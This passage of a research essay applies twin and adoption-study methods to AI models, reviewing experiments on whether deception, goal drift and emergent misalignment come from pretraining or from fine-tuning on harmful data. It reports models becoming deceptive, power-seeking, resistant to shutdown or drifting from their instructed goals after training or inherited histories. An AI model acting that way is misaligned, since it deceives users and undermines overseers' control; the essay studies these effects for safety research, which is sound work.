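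Forking a model improves on human twin and adoption studies because the copies are identical and experimenters can assign them to environments at random. Human twins have already had different experiences by the time anyone tests them, and adoption agencies don't place children at random. Experimenters can also repeat a model's experiences from the same starting point, or put copies of one model through both of the environments they want to compare.

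Twin studies use hundreds or thousands of pairs. Experiments on deployed models would have far fewer independent cases, because only a limited number of organisations pretrain large models from scratch, and extra copies of the same model don't count as new cases. With 12 independent models, a correlation of 0.50 between copies would have a standard error of about 0.22, giving a 95 per cent interval from roughly 0.08 to 0.92.

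Even models from different companies are related, because they learned from much of the same public text. If the persona selection model is right, every large model may have learned to simulate the same pushy salesman. A twin study can't detect a disposition that all models share, because a shared disposition produces no differences between them. The method is therefore better at finding dispositions peculiar to certain models than at testing the claim that pretraining gave all of them the same latent characters.

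Another difference is that upbringing leaves a person's inherited DNA sequence almost unchanged, while fine-tuning on experience changes a model's weights. After six months of such updates, the sales assistant's weights, which stand in for genes, would reflect part of its history. Experimenters can still separate inheritance from environment by saving the starting weights and treating every later update as part of the environment. If they used LoRA, they can remove the update and test the original model with the notes the assistant has written since.

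An adoption study of the sales assistant would swap histories between two different models. Suppose model P became deceptive after its sales job and model Q stayed honest after its own. If Q also deceives when given P's history, that history is enough to make at least two models deceptive. If Q stays honest, something about P's weights mattered. If P stops deceiving when given Q's history, then P doesn't deceive in every shop. Even if Q deceives when given P's history, both models may already have had the same latent disposition to deceive, so it helps to swap histories among several models with different training data.

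### Swapping personas and memories

The existing study closest to an adoption study of AI agents is Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*. They built a society of 50 agents, all running on the same model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Each agent had a fixed prompt describing its persona and a memory it wrote itself. The agents had no task and could post publicly, send private messages, join group workspaces or do nothing.

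In one of these worlds, Alisch and colleagues added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. They saved all the agents' states at intervals and later tested copies outside the world, on 40 tasks that produced 105 measures of personality and behaviour. They also made two kinds of hybrid. One had an ordinary agent's persona and the authoritarian agent's memory, and the other had the authoritarian persona and an ordinary agent's memory. They made both kinds for each of 20 ordinary agents, at ten points in time.

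Each result is the distance of one kind of agent from the centre of the ordinary population, scaled so that 1 is the greatest distance recorded for the unmodified authoritarian agent.

| Persona | Memory | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.19 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0.60 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0.57 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0.90 |

Alisch and colleagues describe either transplant as moving the recipient about 60 per cent of the way towards its donor. Measured between the first and last rows of the table, the figures are 59 per cent for memory and 53 per cent for persona. Memory had the larger effect in 15 of the 20 pairs, and the average difference was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02). The scale measures distance from ordinary agents, not closeness to the donor, so an agent that became strange in some new way could also score 0.60.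 However, a two-dimensional map of the scores places the hybrids between the ordinary agents and the authoritarian one.

The experiment compares the influence of memory with that of a persona written in a prompt. The same weights processed both, so in terms of the twin analogy, every agent had the same genes. The experiment therefore can't show how either would fare against a disposition that training had built into the weights.

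All 20 pairs also shared a single donor, which is like studying adoption by sending 20 children to the same household. The results describe that household's influence fairly precisely, but another household's influence might have been much larger or smaller. Alisch and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the experiment also used only one world and one model. A donor with a mild persona and an eventful memory might give a very different balance.

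The two transplants weren't independent either, because the agent had the authoritarian persona when it wrote the authoritarian memory. The persona influenced which events the agent experienced, which ones it recorded and how it described them. The memory transplant therefore carried some of the persona's influence, a clear case of gene-environment correlation. An experimenter could separate the effects of persona and memory by having an ordinary agent write a diary of the same events, then comparing the effects of the two diaries.

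The main experiment gives some idea of how strongly agents influence their own histories. Alisch and colleagues ran the original society ten times from the same start. Twenty-three pairs of agents each formed lasting ties in at least four runs, compared with about 12 pairs expected from how sociable each agent was. With Llama 4 Scout instead of Qwen, no pair formed lasting ties in four or more runs. With some models, then, part of an agent's "environment" seems to follow from which agents are in the society at the start.

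Alisch and colleagues also tested transplants inside a running world, this time moving both the conversation history and the memory. An ordinary agent that received the authoritarian agent's state did nothing on the platforms for 24 hours. This matched its donor, but only because the donor had already stopped acting. In the reverse transplant, the authoritarian agent took four actions, compared with 49 by its ordinary donor.

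A more revealing test swapped the states of two agents that were more active. One of them sent 1,148 messages to particular agents after receiving the state of a very active agent, compared with 53 when it kept its own. Averaged over the four agents that received a new state in these tests, the balance between private messages and public posts moved 93 per cent of the way to the donor's. Exchanging only the persona prompts of the two active agents moved it 13 per cent. Both kinds of swap changed how active the agents were by 54 per cent. These averages come from very few agents, and a long conversation history gives a model many examples of its donor's behaviour to imitate.

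### Swapping models with different weights

An adoption study needs recipients with different weights to test trained dispositions. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had one model start a series of related tasks, such as buying compatible products within a budget, and another model finish it. The second model received the first one's full record, including its reasoning. They used three pairs of models, drawn from two sizes of Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

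For each habit, such as the average length of a search query, they calculated

π = (v_adopted − v_own) / (v_donor − v_own).

Here v_own and v_donor are the recipient's and donor's averages, each with its own history, and v_adopted is the recipient's average with the donor's history. If a recipient normally averages four words per search, its donor averages ten, and the recipient averages seven after taking over the donor's history, π is 0.5.

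Models that inherited another model's history often began to behave more like that model. When the larger Qwen model inherited the smaller one's shopping history, it mentioned its budget and checked its work almost as rarely as the smaller model did. After inheriting the larger one's history, the smaller model did both more often, and its success rate in shopping rose by roughly 35 percentage points. Across all pairs and tasks, inheriting a history from a stronger model generally helped and inheriting one from a weaker model generally hurt. The pattern held, though the effects were smaller, when Choi and colleagues compared only histories with the same successes and failures.

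Part of the measured shift could be an artefact. Choi and colleagues left out habits on which the two models barely differed, so some of the remaining baseline gaps may have been unusually large by chance. In those cases, the recipient's next reading would tend to fall closer to the donor's even if the record had no influence. But when the researchers removed the donor's reasoning from the record or replaced the record with summaries, fewer habits moved towards the donor, although the baselines were the same. Chance therefore can't explain the whole effect. The result also suggests that the habits depended heavily on having examples to copy, so they might disappear once the record left the context window.

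Choi and colleagues measured working habits, which are easier to copy than values, but their experiment suggests a practical test for the sales assistant. If the shop replaces its model but keeps the old conversation logs, and the new model begins to overstate products in the same way, the logs are at least contributing to the behaviour. A copy of the new model that starts with a placebo history would show whether it would have overstated products without those logs.

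In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B on each other's instruction data as well as their own, then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as giving a different answer when the same odds are worded differently. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared only their fine-tuning data. This suggests that the starting model matters more than later experience, but the main experiment included only two pretrained models and used ordinary instruction data rather than a history that rewards bad conduct.

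## One history given to many different models

This experiment gives the same history to several starting models, whereas a fork gives different histories to copies of one model. If an identical sales job made some models deceptive and left others honest, the difference would have to come partly from the models. Putting every model through the same several histories is better, because it also shows whether a model changes a lot whatever it goes through.

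### A worked example

Suppose three models each go through three jobs. These invented numbers are the percentage-point increases in each model's rate of deception after each job, compared with its rate after a placebo history. The sales results for P and Q are the same as in the earlier two-model example.

| | Sales | Tutoring | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 28 | 14 | 18 | 20 |
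| Model Q | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Model R | 16 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Average | 16 | 8 | 9 | 11 |

The overall average is 11 points. The model effect is a model's own average minus 11, which gives +9 for P, −8 for Q and −1 for R. The history effect is a job's average minus 11, which gives +5 for sales, −3 for tutoring and −2 for programming. If these effects simply added up, the sales job would raise P's rate by 11 + 9 + 5 = 25 points. It actually rises by 28, so the interaction between P and the sales job is +3. For Q the sum is 8 and the actual rise is 4, an interaction of −4. In general,

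I(m, h) = E(m, h) − Ē(m) − Ē(h) + Ē,

where Ē(m) is the model's average over all jobs, Ē(h) is the job's average over all models, and Ē is the overall average.

To compare the three sources of variation, experimenters square each effect and add up the squares over the nine cells. Out of a total of 600, the models account for 438 (0.73), the jobs for 114 (0.19) and the interactions for 48 (0.08). With only one copy per cell, the interaction also includes chance variation, so a proper experiment needs several copies per cell.

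The models' large share could reflect a latent disposition to deceive in P, or it could reflect plasticity, meaning how much a model changes in response to any experience. If plasticity alone were responsible, each model would multiply the effect of every job by its own constant factor, and each cell would equal Ē(m) × Ē(h) / Ē. For P in sales, that is 20 × 16 / 11, or about 29. All nine cells lie within about two points of the values this formula predicts, so the table gives no reason to believe in anything more specific than plasticity.

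It would help to separate the two if the experimenter also rewarded all three models for something harmless, like quoting the warranty period in every reply. If P picks up this habit far more readily than Q, it probably learns everything more readily. If they pick it up equally fast, P's response to the sales job has more to do with deception.

### Seventeen models and thirty-two datasets

AlignmentForecastBench, published in September 2026, is a much larger table of this kind. To build it, Chen, Lee and colleagues (*Alignment Forecasting*, 2026) fine-tuned 17 models on up to 32 datasets, which here stand in for deployment histories. Ten datasets each showed one kind of misconduct in one field, such as flattery in business advice. Six contained correct answers to factual questions. The other 16 came from two real collections of training conversations, some left clean and some with misconduct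 mixed into 10, 25 or 50 per cent of the examples.

The researchers then tested for 16 failure modes, including deception, power-seeking and resistance to shutdown. Each had 200 multiple-choice questions with one misaligned option among four, and the model answered every question 20 times. They counted a failure mode as having emerged only if misaligned answers became significantly more common and the increase exceeded the model's usual drift after harmless training. They estimated this drift separately for each model, using the six factual datasets as placebos, so a model that changed more easily under training had to show a larger increase.

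For the 12 weaker models and 20 of the datasets, Chen and colleagues worked out how much of the variation in these yes-or-no outcomes each factor could explain:

| Source | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Failure mode | 0.08 |
| Dataset | 0.33 |
| Model | 0.19 |
| Interaction of model and dataset, including noise | 0.40 |

The pairing of model and dataset appears to have mattered more than either did alone, but 0.40 is an upper limit on the interaction's share because it includes all the error in the labels. Turning a measurement into a yes or no can also inflate an interaction. If deception in the three-job table counts as emerging when it rises by at least 10 points, it emerges in every job for P, in none for Q and only in sales for R. The interaction's share then rises from 0.08 to 0.20, although the underlying results are the same.

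The other shares also need to be interpreted with care. Chen and colleagues had run only 154 of the 240 possible pairs of model and dataset. They also assigned variation to datasets before models, so any variation that either could explain was attributed to datasets. The shares also depend on what the researchers chose to compare, just as heritability depends on the population studied. Datasets ranging from correct astronomy to deliberate power-seeking are bound to differ in their effects.

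The main purpose of the benchmark is to predict misconduct before anyone trains the model. The forecaster that Chen and colleagues built combines four numbers:

- how often the failure mode emerged in other training runs;
- a language model's rating of how coherently the dataset pushes towards that failure mode;
- a similar rating of how broadly it pushes towards misconduct in general;
- how often the target model chose the misaligned option before fine-tuning.

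They tested the forecaster on the five most capable models and nine datasets, none of which they had used to fit it. Misconduct emerged in 95 of the 426 cases. The forecaster's AUROC was 0.801, which means that when a case where misconduct emerged was paired with one where it didn't, the forecaster gave the first a higher probability in about 80% of pairs.

The model's own rate of misconduct before fine-tuning added little to the forecast. Alone, it had an AUROC of 0.410, which is worse than guessing. In a version of the forecaster fitted on slightly less data, leaving out this rate lowered the AUROC from 0.797 to 0.782, while leaving out both ratings of the dataset lowered it to 0.736. Chen and colleagues describe their forecaster as mostly an estimate of how hazardous a dataset is.

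This counts against the simplest latent explanation, in which the models that become misaligned were already slightly more misaligned than the others. It is weak evidence against subtler versions. Before fine-tuning, the models chose misaligned options only about 3 per cent of the time, which leaves little variation to learn from, and a latent disposition might not show in those answers at all. Internal activations might reveal more.

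Other models' responses to the same dataset were far more informative. When Chen and colleagues showed three leading language models how weaker models had changed after the same fine-tuning, the AUROC of their forecasts rose from between 0.57 and 0.64 to between 0.72 and 0.76. A dataset evidently has many of the same effects on different models.

### Susceptibility without a clear link to size

EMERGE, a benchmark that *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* introduced in November 2026, fills every cell of a smaller table. Its researchers fine-tuned eight open models on 13 harmful datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, flattery and discrimination, on questions outside the subject of the training data. They expressed each change as a fraction of the room left for things to get worse:

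Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

A rise from 20 to 60 per cent gives a Δ of 0.5. A model's susceptibility is the average Δ over behaviours and datasets. In the names below, the number before "B" is the model's size in billions of weights.

| Model | Susceptibility | Change in general ability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 |
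| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 |

Model size doesn't explain the ranking. The largest model came second, and two Gemma models had nearly the same result, although one is three times the size of the other. Fine-tuning on harmless answers to the same prompts produced almost no misconduct, so the harmful content of the answers mattered in most of these models.

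The scores at both ends of the table may be misleading, though. Ministral lost more general ability than any other model, and its share of coherent answers fell by 23 percentage points, so part of its score could be due to damage. Gemma-3-4B lost nearly as much ability but was only moderately susceptible, so damage is unlikely to explain the whole ranking.

At the other end, the average misconduct rate of Qwen3.8-27B went from 13.5 to 13.7 per cent. This model may be unusually resistant to the training, or LoRA may have barely changed it. LoRA didn't modify the state-space model that three-quarters of its 64 layers use to combine information from different words. A simple check would be to ask it medical questions, the subject of its training. If it now gives terrible medical advice but behaves well elsewhere, it learned what it was trained on but didn't generalise it. If its medical advice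 is still good, the training hardly affected it.

The same problem affects the whole comparison, because every model had the same learning rate and a single pass through the data, and identical settings may train some models more strongly than others. Chen and colleagues instead chose settings for each model, which avoids some undertraining but gives the models slightly different histories. A good compromise would be to train each model until it has learned the narrow lesson equally well, then compare how far the misconduct spreads. Repeated training runs are also necessary, since EMERGE has only one per cell and its small error margins therefore leave out the variation between runs.

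EMERGE also offers evidence on whether fine-tuning strengthens the same villainous character in all these models. If it does, models with equal overall misalignment should misbehave in similar ways. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the usual eight questions, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 in Δ on at least one behaviour. Behaviour profiles were more similar at the highest scores, perhaps only because they had less room to differ. These results are hard to reconcile with a single shared villain, though the models could still share a larger set of characters.

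### Continuing another agent's record

Experimenters can also give the same history, stored as text, to several models. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Inherited Goal Drift*, using a stock-trading simulation. The agent's instructions were to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders urged it to cut emissions. The drift score was 0 if all the money was in profitable stocks and 1 if it was all in low-emission ones. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted, while GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly did.

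The researchers then gave each of these more robust models a record of GPT-4o-mini drifting and had it continue for ten more steps. Most picked up at least some of the drift, and Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally made it worse. With step-by-step reasoning, Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to maximising profit.

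In a harder version, the agent had to cut emissions for 32 steps as a means to an end and then switch to profit. GPT-4o-mini acted as the agent for those 32 steps and the next ten, and then another model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently eliminated the drift within ten steps.

These results show that a model that doesn't drift over its own history can still drift when given another model's. They are weaker evidence about values, because the new model inherited GPT-4o-mini's portfolio as well as its messages, and the drift score counted stocks that GPT-4o-mini had bought. In the harder version, most models put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the old ones. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions required agents to use their whole budget, but it looks more like inertia than a new concern for the environment. The wording of the instructions also mattered,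 since GPT-5-mini struggled until the researchers stated that the budget included stocks already held.

No single trait fully explains the differences between the models. Menon and colleagues tested whether models that put the developer's instructions above a user's would resist drift better. Qwen3-235B scored just below the two GPT models at putting the developer's instructions first, but it readily inherited drift. In a simulated emergency room, where the instructions were to put insured patients first and the pressure was to favour the sickest, only Qwen3-235B kept noticeable drift after taking over a record of agents under pressure. Qwen may therefore be easily swayed by context in general, while the other models' responses depended more on the task. A record in which GPT-4o-mini stayed on goal would be a useful placebo, and testing several drifting records would show whether the ranking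 of models depends on the record used.

### When every model responds alike

Suppose instead that P, Q and R all became equally deceptive after the sales job. The job might have taught all three to deceive, or it might have triggered a pushy salesman persona that they had all learned from similar pretraining data.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuning four open models from three families on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. Every model became misaligned on every dataset, at rates from 17 to 35 per cent. After fine-tuning on harmless advice about the same subjects, no rate exceeded 0.5 per cent. The method in the worked example attributes 0.42 of the variation among the 12 results from harmful advice to the model, 0.18 to the dataset and 0.40 to the interaction between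 them. But each result rests on only 240 answers, and sampling noise alone would be expected to produce nearly half of that interaction, so the models' similarity is much clearer than their differences.

Vetter and colleagues also found similar changes inside the models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features associated with sarcasm, manipulation and requests for an "uncensored" assistant, and weakened features associated with refusal. The researchers then ran a million web pages through the models to see what kind of text might have produced these features. The pages that activated the features most strongly included descriptions of fictional villains and accounts of domination and abuse. However, the models' pretraining data is secret, so the pages came from an open collection, and a page can activate a feature without having helped create it.

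In another test, GPT-4o-mini wrote 1,000 example conversations based on pages that had activated a villain feature in Gemma 3. Fine-tuning Gemma 2 on these conversations made as many as 10.8 per cent of its answers misaligned, about the same share as fine-tuning it on conversations based on one of its own features. The two models seem to respond to the same themes, but they come from the same developer, so a test across companies would give better evidence of what models in general share.

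Uniform results could have explanations other than shared personas. Erosion of safety training, which nearly all released models have had, cannot be the whole explanation, because Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the effect in models without any. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that no evil persona is needed. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, they found that fine-tuned models gave more evil answers to questions that the original model represented as closer to the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep different characters distinct. If so, models that have all learned the same villains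 could still differ in susceptibility because this ability is more fragile in some of them.

### Models that never read about the character

To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to include models whose pretraining data left out the relevant characters, which almost no experiment does. Suppose a sales job rewards only exaggeration. If an ordinary model starts to exaggerate and also flatters its managers and hides its mistakes, while a model that never read about swindlers only exaggerates, the ordinary model probably already had the whole character. If both models develop all three behaviours, stories about swindlers weren't necessary. Vetter and colleagues say that filtering out or adding documents about such characters during pretraining would test their account directly, but they lacked the resources to do it.

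Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Alignment Pretraining*. They compared four models with 6.9 billion weights that differed only in what their pretraining data said about AI. One learned from ordinary text. Another learned from text filtered by keyword to remove most discussion of AI, including fictional villains such as HAL 9000. The other two learned from ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents about AIs behaving badly or well. The researchers then asked each model to choose, as an AI assistant, between an aligned and a misaligned action.

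| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices before post-training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% |

Pretraining text about AI can therefore shape a model's dispositions before any post-training. But the resulting differences did not protect the models from emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training, then fine-tuned them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports recommendations. Every model became broadly misaligned on every dataset, and no kind of pretraining was consistently better than the others.

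Emergent misalignment evidently doesn't depend on a large supply of stories about evil machines, though it could still depend on stories about evil people. The filter targeted text about AI, robots and other non-human minds, so the filtered model was still trained on plenty of text about human swindlers, tyrants and quacks. Its post-training also included about 150,000 safety examples, which may have reintroduced some of what the filter had removed. With only one pretraining run of each kind, small differences between the models could be due to chance.

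Filtering out human villains would be much harder, since they appear in most fiction, history and news. Even complete filtering might not work. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that removing text related to biological weapons left models ignorant of the subject even after attempts to retrain them. Yet models whose pretraining data lacked toxic or harmful text did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than ordinary models. A model may lack a technical fact that nobody wrote down, but it could perhaps piece together a villain from ordinary knowledge of selfishness, lying and what people want.

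Adding an invented character is more practical than removing a common one. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours for each pretraining run, but the documents about aligned AI worked nearly as well when they added them only in a final stage, about 1 per cent of the total training. After post-training, those models made misaligned choices 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent for models trained on the documents from the start.

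An experimenter could train one copy of a pretrained model on thousands of stories about shopkeepers in an imaginary town who exaggerate battery life, never lie about prices and always blame the courier for late deliveries. A second copy would be trained on equally long stories about the same town that leave out those habits. Both copies would then get the same post-training and be fine-tuned on the same sales job, which would reward only exaggerating battery life. If fine-tuning can bring out a character the model has already learned, only the copy trained on the shopkeepers' habits should start blaming the courier.

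## Predicting the shift from the model before exposure

If a sales job only brings out a deceptive character that a model already had, researchers should be able to find some sign of it before the job starts. Suppose model P becomes far more deceptive than model Q in the same shop. On the latent view, P and Q already differed at release, and a good enough measurement of that difference would have predicted which would change more. On the created view, the job itself produced the deception, so a forecaster would learn most from the record of what happened to each model in the shop.

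How a model behaves in ordinary tests seems to be a poor guide to how it will change. In the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, the rate of misconduct before fine-tuning predicted new misconduct worse than guessing did. Other researchers have looked for predictors in the model's activations instead.

### Extracting a direction and projecting data onto it

The usual tool is a persona direction, which a team led by Runjin Chen introduced in 2025 as a "persona vector". According to Beckmann and Butlin, the team compared a model's activations when prompted to show a trait with its activations when prompted to suppress it. The differences gave directions for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and these directions predicted the personality shifts that fine-tuning produced.

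Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, adapted the method to models that have had no post-training and so don't reliably follow instructions. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Describe a character who has the trait ("Alex operates with intent to cause harm") and one with the opposite trait, then ask what Alex would do in some situation, such as finding a neighbour's wallet.
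2. Have the model write the continuations, and keep only those that a judge model rates as coherent and clearly in character.
3. Record the activations at one layer of the model, averaged over the words it wrote.
4. Subtract the average for the opposite character from the average for the character with the trait.

The persona direction is v = h⁺ − h⁻, where h⁺ and h⁻ are the two averages. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used 20 situations and five wordings of each description so that v would depend more on the trait than on any one story.

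To forecast a shift, an experimenter runs the planned history through the starting model without training it, and does the same with a placebo history. The forecast is how much further the real history lies along the direction:

F = (a_history − a_placebo) · v / ‖v‖.

Here a_history and a_placebo are the average activations, the dot multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose v, the direction for deception, is (3, 4), which has length 5. If the sales history differs from its placebo by (2, 3), then F is (6 + 12)/5, or 3.6. If a tutoring history differs from its placebo by (2, −1), then F is (6 − 4)/5, or 0.4. We would therefore predict that selling will make the model more deceptive than tutoring will.

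Projections can also show afterwards whether the forecast was right, but only if the starting model reads the text both times, because fine-tuning changes how a model represents text as well as what it writes. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) measured how Assistant-like the answers of several fine-tuned models were. For one of them, the score fell by about 0.06 standard deviations when the starting model read the answers and by about 0.63 when the fine-tuned model read them.

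### Directions that form early in pretraining

The persona selection model implies that these directions exist before post-training. To find out when they form, Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted directions for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) from 17 checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3-7B. They found working directions within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining. Adding one of these early directions to the post-trained model's activations made its answers show more of the corresponding trait.

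The directions kept changing after that. The cosine similarity between the earliest and final versions was only about 0.3, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. The traits also developed at different speeds. The evil direction reached full strength after about 12 billion tokens, while the humour direction barely worked even at the end of pretraining. A second model, Apertus-8B, gave broadly similar results, except that its evil directions had almost no effect on the finished model if they came from before 13 trillion tokens, which was late in its pretraining.

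This is good evidence that post-training doesn't build these traits from nothing, but it doesn't show a latent disposition to do harm. A model needs some representation of cruelty to predict the next line of a crime novel, just as a novelist needs one to write it, and having one doesn't make either of them cruel. The effects were also modest. In one set of tests on a model without post-training, adding the evil direction raised the average evil score from 1.6 to about 14 out of 100. If every large model has such a direction, its existence also can't explain why P changes and Q doesn't.

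Failing to find a direction for a trait also doesn't prove that none exists. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes a trait for which the standard procedure found no usable direction, but a direction taken from a related fine-tuned model worked.

### Forecasting which questions will go wrong

Researchers have had more success in predicting which questions a fine-tuned model will answer badly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two 32-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5 on narrowly harmful data, such as insecure code and risky financial advice. The test questions included 1,414 that ordinary users might ask and 320 on harmful subjects, and judges scored the answers for harmlessness from 0 to 100.

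The researchers based the forecasts only on the activations that each question produced before the harmful fine-tuning. They projected these activations onto 150 random directions, squared the results and fitted a regression to predict the harmlessness scores after fine-tuning. On questions left out of the fitting, the regression explained between 22 and 52 per cent of the variation in scores. Its typical error was 16 to 21 points, compared with 24 to 27 points for guessing the average.

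Because the directions were random, the forecasts didn't depend on finding anything that looked like an evil character. The regression may have relied on a question's topic or format. It was also fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, so no one could have used it to predict the shift before the first harmful training run.

Zhang and colleagues tested the latent view more directly by comparing the harmfully fine-tuned model with the pretrained model, which had not yet been trained to be harmless. If harmful fine-tuning only reveals a character the model already had, both models should do badly on the same questions. Their scores correlated at about 0.30 on average in the two larger sets of questions, which accounts for only 9 per cent of the variation.

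Some individual questions went the opposite way, with the fine-tuned model scoring lower where the pretrained model had scored higher. When a user who has had enough of their husband asked what to do, the pretrained coding model scored 68 for harmlessness, the post-trained model 99 and the model fine-tuned on insecure code 94. On a question about making a quick buck, in a version with a template for the answer, they scored 96, 100 and 74. Zhang and colleagues also note that if the starting model alone decided the outcome, every harmful dataset would reduce harmlessness on the same questions to the same degree, which didn't happen.

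In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li and colleagues needed just one number per question, its distance from the training data:

d(x) = 1 − cos(a(x), c).

Here a(x) is the starting model's activation at the end of question x, and c is the average activation over the prompts in the harmful dataset. They took 822 questions from Chatbot Arena, a public collection of conversations with AI models, choosing ones that a small model had answered harmfully when told to be evil. They tested 12 combinations of six models and four datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports recommendations. A judge scored how evil the fine-tuned models' answers were, from 0 to 100.

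The rank correlation between a question's distance from the training data and the evil in the model's answers was −0.07 before fine-tuning and averaged −0.73 after it. The questions closest to the training data therefore weren't already getting more evil answers before fine-tuning.

The figure of −0.73 overstates how predictable single questions are. Li and colleagues sorted the questions by distance and averaged the scores in groups of up to 20, which removes much of the variation between questions. They also reported the layer of each model that gave the strongest correlation, although the pattern appeared in many layers. The judge's scores correlated with a human's at only about 0.6.

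Differences in how open-ended the questions are could also explain part of the result. "What should I do with my savings?" leaves more room for an evil answer than "Translate this sentence". In the three advice datasets, which account for eight of the 12 combinations, open-ended questions also tended to be closer to the training data. Insecure code showed no strong link of this kind, so open-endedness is less likely to explain its results. When Li and colleagues repeated the test on a broader set of 2,000 questions, four models trained on insecure code had an average correlation of −0.75.

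Distance was much less useful for predicting the effect of small changes in wording. When Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of eight standard questions, evil scores for different versions of the same question spread over 51 to 74 points on average, and distance had almost no correlation with these changes. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned models' earlier scores did better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75, but it again required a model that had already gone wrong.

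### The dispute over an evil persona

Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training data, and they reject the idea that the model takes on a general evil persona. One reason is how much the data's format matters. They changed the format of datasets but kept the content, for example by turning a chat answer about liking out-of-tune recorder solos into a computer function that returns the same sentence. This cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5 per cent on average. If the model had simply learned "I am evil" from the content, the format should have had less effect.

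But a supporter of the persona view could have predicted this result. In the original experiments on insecure code, having the user say the code was for a security class prevented most of the misconduct, apparently because it changed what the code implied about its writer. Rewriting medical advice as code may also change what it implies about its writer. Someone who tells a worried blood donor something false seems careless or malicious, while the same false rule in a function could be a bug.

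They also compared the directions inside the fine-tuned models that separate misaligned answers from aligned ones. If all harmful datasets strengthened one evil persona, these directions should be similar across datasets. In OLMo, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but for medical advice and insecure code it was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model even made that model more misaligned.

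This is strong evidence against a single villainous persona that every dataset brings out in the same form, but weaker evidence against several such personas or a shared mechanism. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) traced misalignment to attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one word to another. Three of the five most important locations were the same in every fine-tuned model it studied. This overlap would be stronger evidence of a shared mechanism for misalignment if harmless fine-tuning on a new style relied on different heads.

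Finally, Li and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with ordinary models that they had told to be evil or shown eight examples of evil answers. They reasoned that if fine-tuning produces an evil persona, a model prompted to play one should show the same link between distance and evil.

| Method | Average correlation with distance | Range across four models | Average evil score |
|---|---|---|---|
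| Fine-tuning on insecure code | −0.75 | −0.86 to −0.64 | 28 |
| Instruction to be evil | −0.08 | −0.66 to +0.69 | 50 |
| Eight evil examples | +0.43 | −0.01 to +0.77 | 17 |

The averages are clearly different, but the effect of the instruction to be evil varied widely between models. Its correlation was −0.66 in OLMo, almost the same as after fine-tuning, and +0.69 in Gemma. An instruction also applies equally to every question, whereas a model that has learned a persona from examples might adopt it more readily in situations that resemble those examples.

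Beckmann and Butlin give the best reply to Li and colleagues. They argue that training on insecure code can't plausibly create the patterns of computation needed to give evil medical advice, hold tyrannical political opinions and invite Hitler to dinner, so those patterns must already exist in the weights, and fine-tuning opens a gate to them. If so, distance could measure how far the gate opens for a particular question, which would make Li's main result compatible with the persona view.

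The reply explains why answers to unrelated questions should be evil rather than, say, full of code, which distance doesn't explain. It is less convincing as evidence of latent values. Ordinary models can also write a poisoner's confession, and post-training teaches them not to use their ability to produce evil text. For the disposition to be latent, the model must already have been inclined to use that ability under some trigger. Beckmann and Butlin's argument does not establish whether the fine-tuning triggered that inclination or created it.

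### Why a good forecast can leave the question open

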